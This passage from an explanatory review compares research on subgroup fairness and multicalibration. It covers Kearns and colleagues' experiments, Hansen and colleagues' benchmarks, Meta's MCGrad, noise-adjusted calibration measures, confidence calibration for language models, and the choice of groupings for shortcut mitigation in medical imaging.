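From the most accurate model to the fairest, the error rose by less than 2 percentage points on Student and by far more on Communities and Crime. On Communities and Crime, though, much of the reduction in disparity came early. Training cut the largest weighted disparity from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rose from 12% to 16%. The gap between the worst subgroup's number of false positives and the number the overall rate would give fell from about 52 communities to fewer than 10, while the model misclassified about 80 more communities in total.

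The Student result is weaker than it looks because the disparities under the two kinds of constraint differ by less than one false positive (0.002 × 396 ≈ 0.8). Marginal constraints reduced the weighted disparity to 0.002 at best, while subgroup constraints removed it entirely with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Intersections may also account for only part of the gap on the other datasets. The marginal method needs yes-or-no groups, so Kearns and colleagues split continuous attributes at their mean, while the audit allowed any cutoff. A model that is fair to people above and below the average age may still be unfair to people over 60, and the audit would count that as subgroup unfairness even though it involves only one attribute.

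The search could also have missed unfair subgroups. To check, they ran the game with just two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and directly measured the disparity on a grid of 400 subgroups. The largest weighted disparity fell from 0.028 to under 0.0028 in about 1,300 rounds, so the heuristic worked well in this easy case. It worked less well on Adult, where training had not converged after about 180,000 rounds. All of these results are in-sample, like those of the first experiment.

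### When ordinary training is already enough

The comparison with ordinary training came out quite differently for calibration. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets and 1,700 times on two image and two language datasets. For each dataset, they chose 10 to 20 overlapping subgroups, such as "Black Women" or "Married, Age > 60", each with more than 0.5% of the records. They tested the original correction algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family of algorithms by Haghtalab and colleagues, which treats multicalibration as a game.

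They also tested older methods that ignore subgroups. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces each score with a rate estimated from the outcomes at nearby scores, on the condition that a higher score never gets a lower rate. On MEPS, a survey used to predict medical visits, the largest calibration error on any of the chosen subgroups was:

| Base model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson | Haghtalab |
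|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

The first three models predict fairly accurate probabilities on their own, and neither algorithm improved them significantly. Multicalibration helped the last three a lot, as their probabilities are less accurate. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of that improvement.

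Hansen and colleagues let the share of the training data reserved for correction vary up to 100%, and chose the setting with the lowest worst-group error on validation data. The identical errors for all six models suggest that this setting used all the data for correction and left none to train the model. The resulting accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network. Only about 17% of the people in MEPS have the outcome, so predicting "no" for everyone would be about 83% accurate. The weak models therefore appear to have improved by predicting "no" for nearly everyone.

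On three other tabular datasets, models that were already calibrated gained between 0 and 0.01. On HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, even good models could gain 0.03 to 0.07. The neural network there had the lowest worst-group error when 40% of the training data was reserved for correction, but its accuracy was highest, by about 2 percentage points, when only 10% was reserved.

Good models need little correction, as one would expect. Every correction of a subgroup's scores lowers the squared error, so training a model to minimise that error should already have made any correction the model is flexible enough to represent. Theorists have proved versions of this for neural networks, assuming an idealised training procedure. The argument doesn't apply to naive Bayes, which assumes that a person's attributes are independent given the outcome and so usually produces overconfident scores.

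Multicalibration helped more on image and language data. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, for instance from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. For a model of product reviews, it reduced the error from 0.094 to 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression. However, it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%. For a model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression gave a lower error than the Hébert-Johnson algorithm (0.032 compared with 0.043).

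Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. This is good advice for anyone with a short list of subgroups, because isotonic regression has no settings to tune. Tuning either multicalibration algorithm on 100,000 records could take one to two hours, and many settings made no improvement.

### Hundreds of models at Meta

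The strongest evidence in favour of multicalibration comes from Meta, which uses it. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta has deployed on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. Most of the researchers work at Meta.

MCGrad fits a series of small decision trees to a person's features and the model's current score. It adjusts the score, then repeats the process with the new one. A tree can split on both features and scores, so one branch might contain women over 40 with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, which is the kind of set that multicalibration checks. The engineer names the features to protect, such as age and country, but does not have to list subgroups. Training stops when the error on held-out data starts to rise. If even the first round makes predictions worse, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged.

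In randomized online tests on 27 models, the MCGrad version significantly outperformed the existing one on 24. The existing versions already used Platt scaling, which corrects scores with a simple S-shaped curve and ignores subgroups. On a second platform, Meta compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods. The median changes were:

| | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
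|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration error | −54% | −58% |
| Log loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Precision-recall score | +0.3% | +0.06% |

Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and the precision-recall score measures how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above those who don't. So a typical model became much better calibrated and slightly better at prediction. Some models got worse, and in the second period the calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

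The production results are all averages over everyone, and none reports the error on any subgroup. They show that MCGrad is good for business, but they don't show whether it protects minorities. On the second platform, the models without MCGrad were also uncalibrated, so a simpler method might have achieved much of the drop in calibration error.

On 11 public benchmark datasets, MCGrad reduced the worst subgroup's error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. Tax and colleagues say this contradicts the finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. However, their base model was logistic regression, and MCGrad adds hundreds of decision trees to it. MCGrad also reduced log loss by about 10%, so part of its advantage probably comes from turning a weak model into a stronger one. The benchmarks do not compare MCGrad with decision trees trained on all the data from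 the start, which would be a fair test. This objection is weaker for the 27 models in the online tests, which were already boosted decision trees.

Sample size may also explain some of the disagreement, because multicalibration needs a lot of data. The largest dataset in these benchmarks has 3.2 million records, while the largest tabular dataset Hansen and colleagues used has 200,000.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect methods like MCGrad to work. Earlier algorithms sort scores into bins at every step and correct each bin separately, so they can overfit when bins contain few people. Methods like MCGrad need to round the scores only once, at the end. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon proved that such a method achieves multicalibration on every subgroup in a class if the trees are flexible enough, whereas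 Meta's own theory covered only an average over subgroups. The method may not need less data, because more flexible trees take more data to fit.

### How the measurement changes the answer

A study's conclusion can depend on how it measures calibration error. The usual measure is computed by sorting people into ten bins by score and averaging the gaps between scores and outcomes. Hansen and colleagues preferred a smoothed version, which compares people with similar scores without fixed bins. On MEPS, the Haghtalab method cut a decision tree's worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.156 by the binned measure but only from 0.166 to 0.155 by the smoothed one. With more than 100,000 examples, the two measures nearly always agreed.

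*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, avoids both bins and smoothing. It sorts the members of a subgroup by score and keeps a running total of outcomes minus scores, divided by the number of members. The error is the difference between the total's highest and lowest values. In the earlier example, half of the women had a score of 0.2 and a true rate of 30%, and half had a score of 0.8 and a true rate of 70%. Apart from noise, the total rises to 0.05 and returns to zero, so the error is about 0.05, even though the women's average score is exactly right.

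Taking the largest such error over many subgroups mostly picks out noise. Guy and colleagues generated 1,000 random subgroups of Californian households, some with as few as ten members, and tested a model that predicts whether a household has a tablet computer. They computed the largest error with and without an adjustment for the noise expected in each subgroup:

| | Before isotonic regression | After isotonic regression |
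|---|---|---|
| Largest error, unadjusted | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| Largest error, adjusted for noise | 0.057 | 0.017 |

The unadjusted measure suggests that isotonic regression made the worst subgroup's scores less accurate, but the adjusted measure shows an improvement of more than two thirds. Even perfectly calibrated scores would have produced an unadjusted error of about 0.2 by chance on these small subgroups.

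Hansen and colleagues used an unadjusted maximum, although over far fewer and larger subgroups. A subgroup with 0.5% of MEPS has about 55 members. If its true rate is 17%, its observed rate would differ from that by about 4 percentage points on average by chance, and by more in the test set, which contains only some of those members. Much of the error of about 0.08 that good models had on MEPS could therefore be noise, which no correction can remove.

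Adjusting for noise makes small subgroups count for less. For the same error, a subgroup with 1% of the population counts a tenth as much as the whole population. It would count only a hundredth as much under the size weighting that Kearns and colleagues use, so the noise adjustment discounts small subgroups less, and it is statistically justified. But when scores are badly wrong overall, the adjusted measure may reflect only the overall error. For example, the figure of 0.057 before isotonic regression is the error on all households.

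The benchmark figures for MCGrad use a related measure, which divides each subgroup's error by its expected noise. This measures the strength of the evidence for an error rather than its size, so the same error produces a figure about twice as high with four times the data. The size of the error behind a value of 20 therefore depends on the size of the dataset, and in a huge dataset the error may be trivial.

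### Ten subgroups or a thousand

The theory of multicalibration covers collections such as every subgroup that a linear threshold rule can describe, but experiments have mostly used short lists of subgroups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which estimates and corrects multicalibration error without a set of clean labels, restricts its main experiments to finite collections of subgroups and score bins. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) changed the definition for its experiments to require calibration on each whole subgroup. The original definition exempts a small fraction of each subgroup, and checking this directly would mean examining a vast number of possible exemptions.

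A finding that good models are already calibrated on 15 sizeable groups is therefore weak evidence that they are calibrated on the thousands of narrower ones. Guy and colleagues give one example, for households in Orange County. Isotonic regression brought the overall error down to what chance would produce, but the worst of the 1,000 random subgroups still had an error 4.5 times its expected standard deviation. If all the subgroups were perfectly calibrated and independent, the largest value would typically be about 3.8, so isotonic regression probably left a real error in at least one subgroup. That error would be hard to act on because the worst subgroup's definition combines language, the sexes of the householders, whether the Census Bureau had to guess if they had a telephone, and two technical survey weights.

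The MCGrad benchmarks allow a more direct comparison, because Tax and colleagues measured the error on both a short list of fewer than 15 subgroups and a large collection generated from combinations of features. The average reduction in the worst subgroup's error was:

| Method | Short list | Generated collection |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
| Hébert-Johnson, given the short list | 36% | 1% |
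| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

The Hébert-Johnson algorithm helped the subgroups it was given and hardly anyone else. MCGrad was given only the features that define those subgroups, not the list of subgroups itself, and still did better on them. A method that searches a rich class can therefore protect the subgroups on a short list without being given the list, at least with this much data. Hansen and colleagues had suggested testing whether correcting a richer class would help the simpler groups people care about, and this result is some evidence that it does.

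### Confidence scores for language models

More recently, researchers have used multicalibration to estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied it to scores that predict whether an answer is a hallucination, meaning a confident falsehood. The subgroups consist of questions and answers, not people, and the correction leaves the language model unchanged.

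Confidence scores that look accurate overall can still be wrong for many users. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3, which was trained mainly on English, was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, which was designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. An audit only in English would not have detected LLaMA3's poor calibration in other languages.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such errors without specifying subgroups. Their method learns to place questions close together when the model's confidence is wrong in the same direction, then averages the errors among neighbours. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, they often found overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others, which cancelled out in the overall figures. In the regions with the largest errors, correcting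 scores locally worked better than isotonic regression. But some models were wrong in much the same way on every kind of question, and for those a correction that ignores subgroups may be enough.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show how large the hidden errors can be. They studied answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, along with the reasoning it writes before answering. After a correction by topic, answers about computer security with confidence scores between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated:

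| Answers about computer security | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other reasoning | 76.4% | 90.6% |

Adding subgroups based on features of the reasoning, such as expressions of uncertainty or revisions of an earlier claim, lowered the squared error on new questions by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks. The stronger requirement therefore made individual scores more accurate, but the calibration error by topic stayed about the same, even though the topics were what the provider had set out to protect.

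### Training on one set of groups to protect another

Fedorova and colleagues also tried correcting for the reasoning subgroups alone. Calibration across topics was substantially better than with a correction that ignored subgroups, even though the method never used the topics. The errors seem to depend more on how the model reasoned than on the question's topic.

Alloula and colleagues found something similar in their chest X-ray experiment, where grouping images by pacemaker and diagnosis helped the worse-off sex more than grouping them by sex. Across their four datasets, they tried 15 groupings with two methods that reweight the training data, and 12 with two methods that change the model. Some groupings used one attribute and others combined two or three. They also split groups at random and deliberately mislabelled up to half of the records.

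To test whether weakening the shortcut explains the results, they measured how much the training data still differed from balanced data after reweighting each set of groups. The difference was 0.527 in the original data. Reweighting by sex did not change it, while balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis lowered it to 0.113. Some imbalance remains because 80% of the images that contradict the shortcut still come from one sex. Adding sex to the grouping removes the remaining difference.

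The remaining difference correlated strongly with performance (0.73 to 0.97, depending on the dataset and method). However, nearly all the groupings score either 0.527 or close to 0.113, so the correlation mostly confirms that groupings that isolate the shortcut work better than those that don't. Calculating the measure also requires knowing what the shortcut is.

This explains why some groupings failed to help, but not why they did worse than no mitigation. Alloula and colleagues suspect that the mitigation methods perform slightly worse than ordinary training on the same data, so a grouping that brings no benefit lowers performance. The drop was larger for methods that change the model. With one of these methods, grouping handwritten digits by the attribute that showed the disparity lowered the AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by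 up to 0.14.

The right groups helped even when many labels were wrong. Performance began to drop once more than 10% were wrong, but with half of them wrong, the two reweighting methods still averaged 74.1% accuracy for the worse-off sex or its equivalent, compared with 70.5% for ordinary training. Knowing roughly what caused a disparity was therefore more useful than knowing exactly who it affected.

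It still makes sense to measure performance on the protected groups, because no one would learn of a disparity between the sexes without comparing them. Alloula and colleagues recommend using different groups only for training. To train on the groups that help, a hospital would first need to record which patients have pacemakers or find a method that can recognise a pacemaker in the image.
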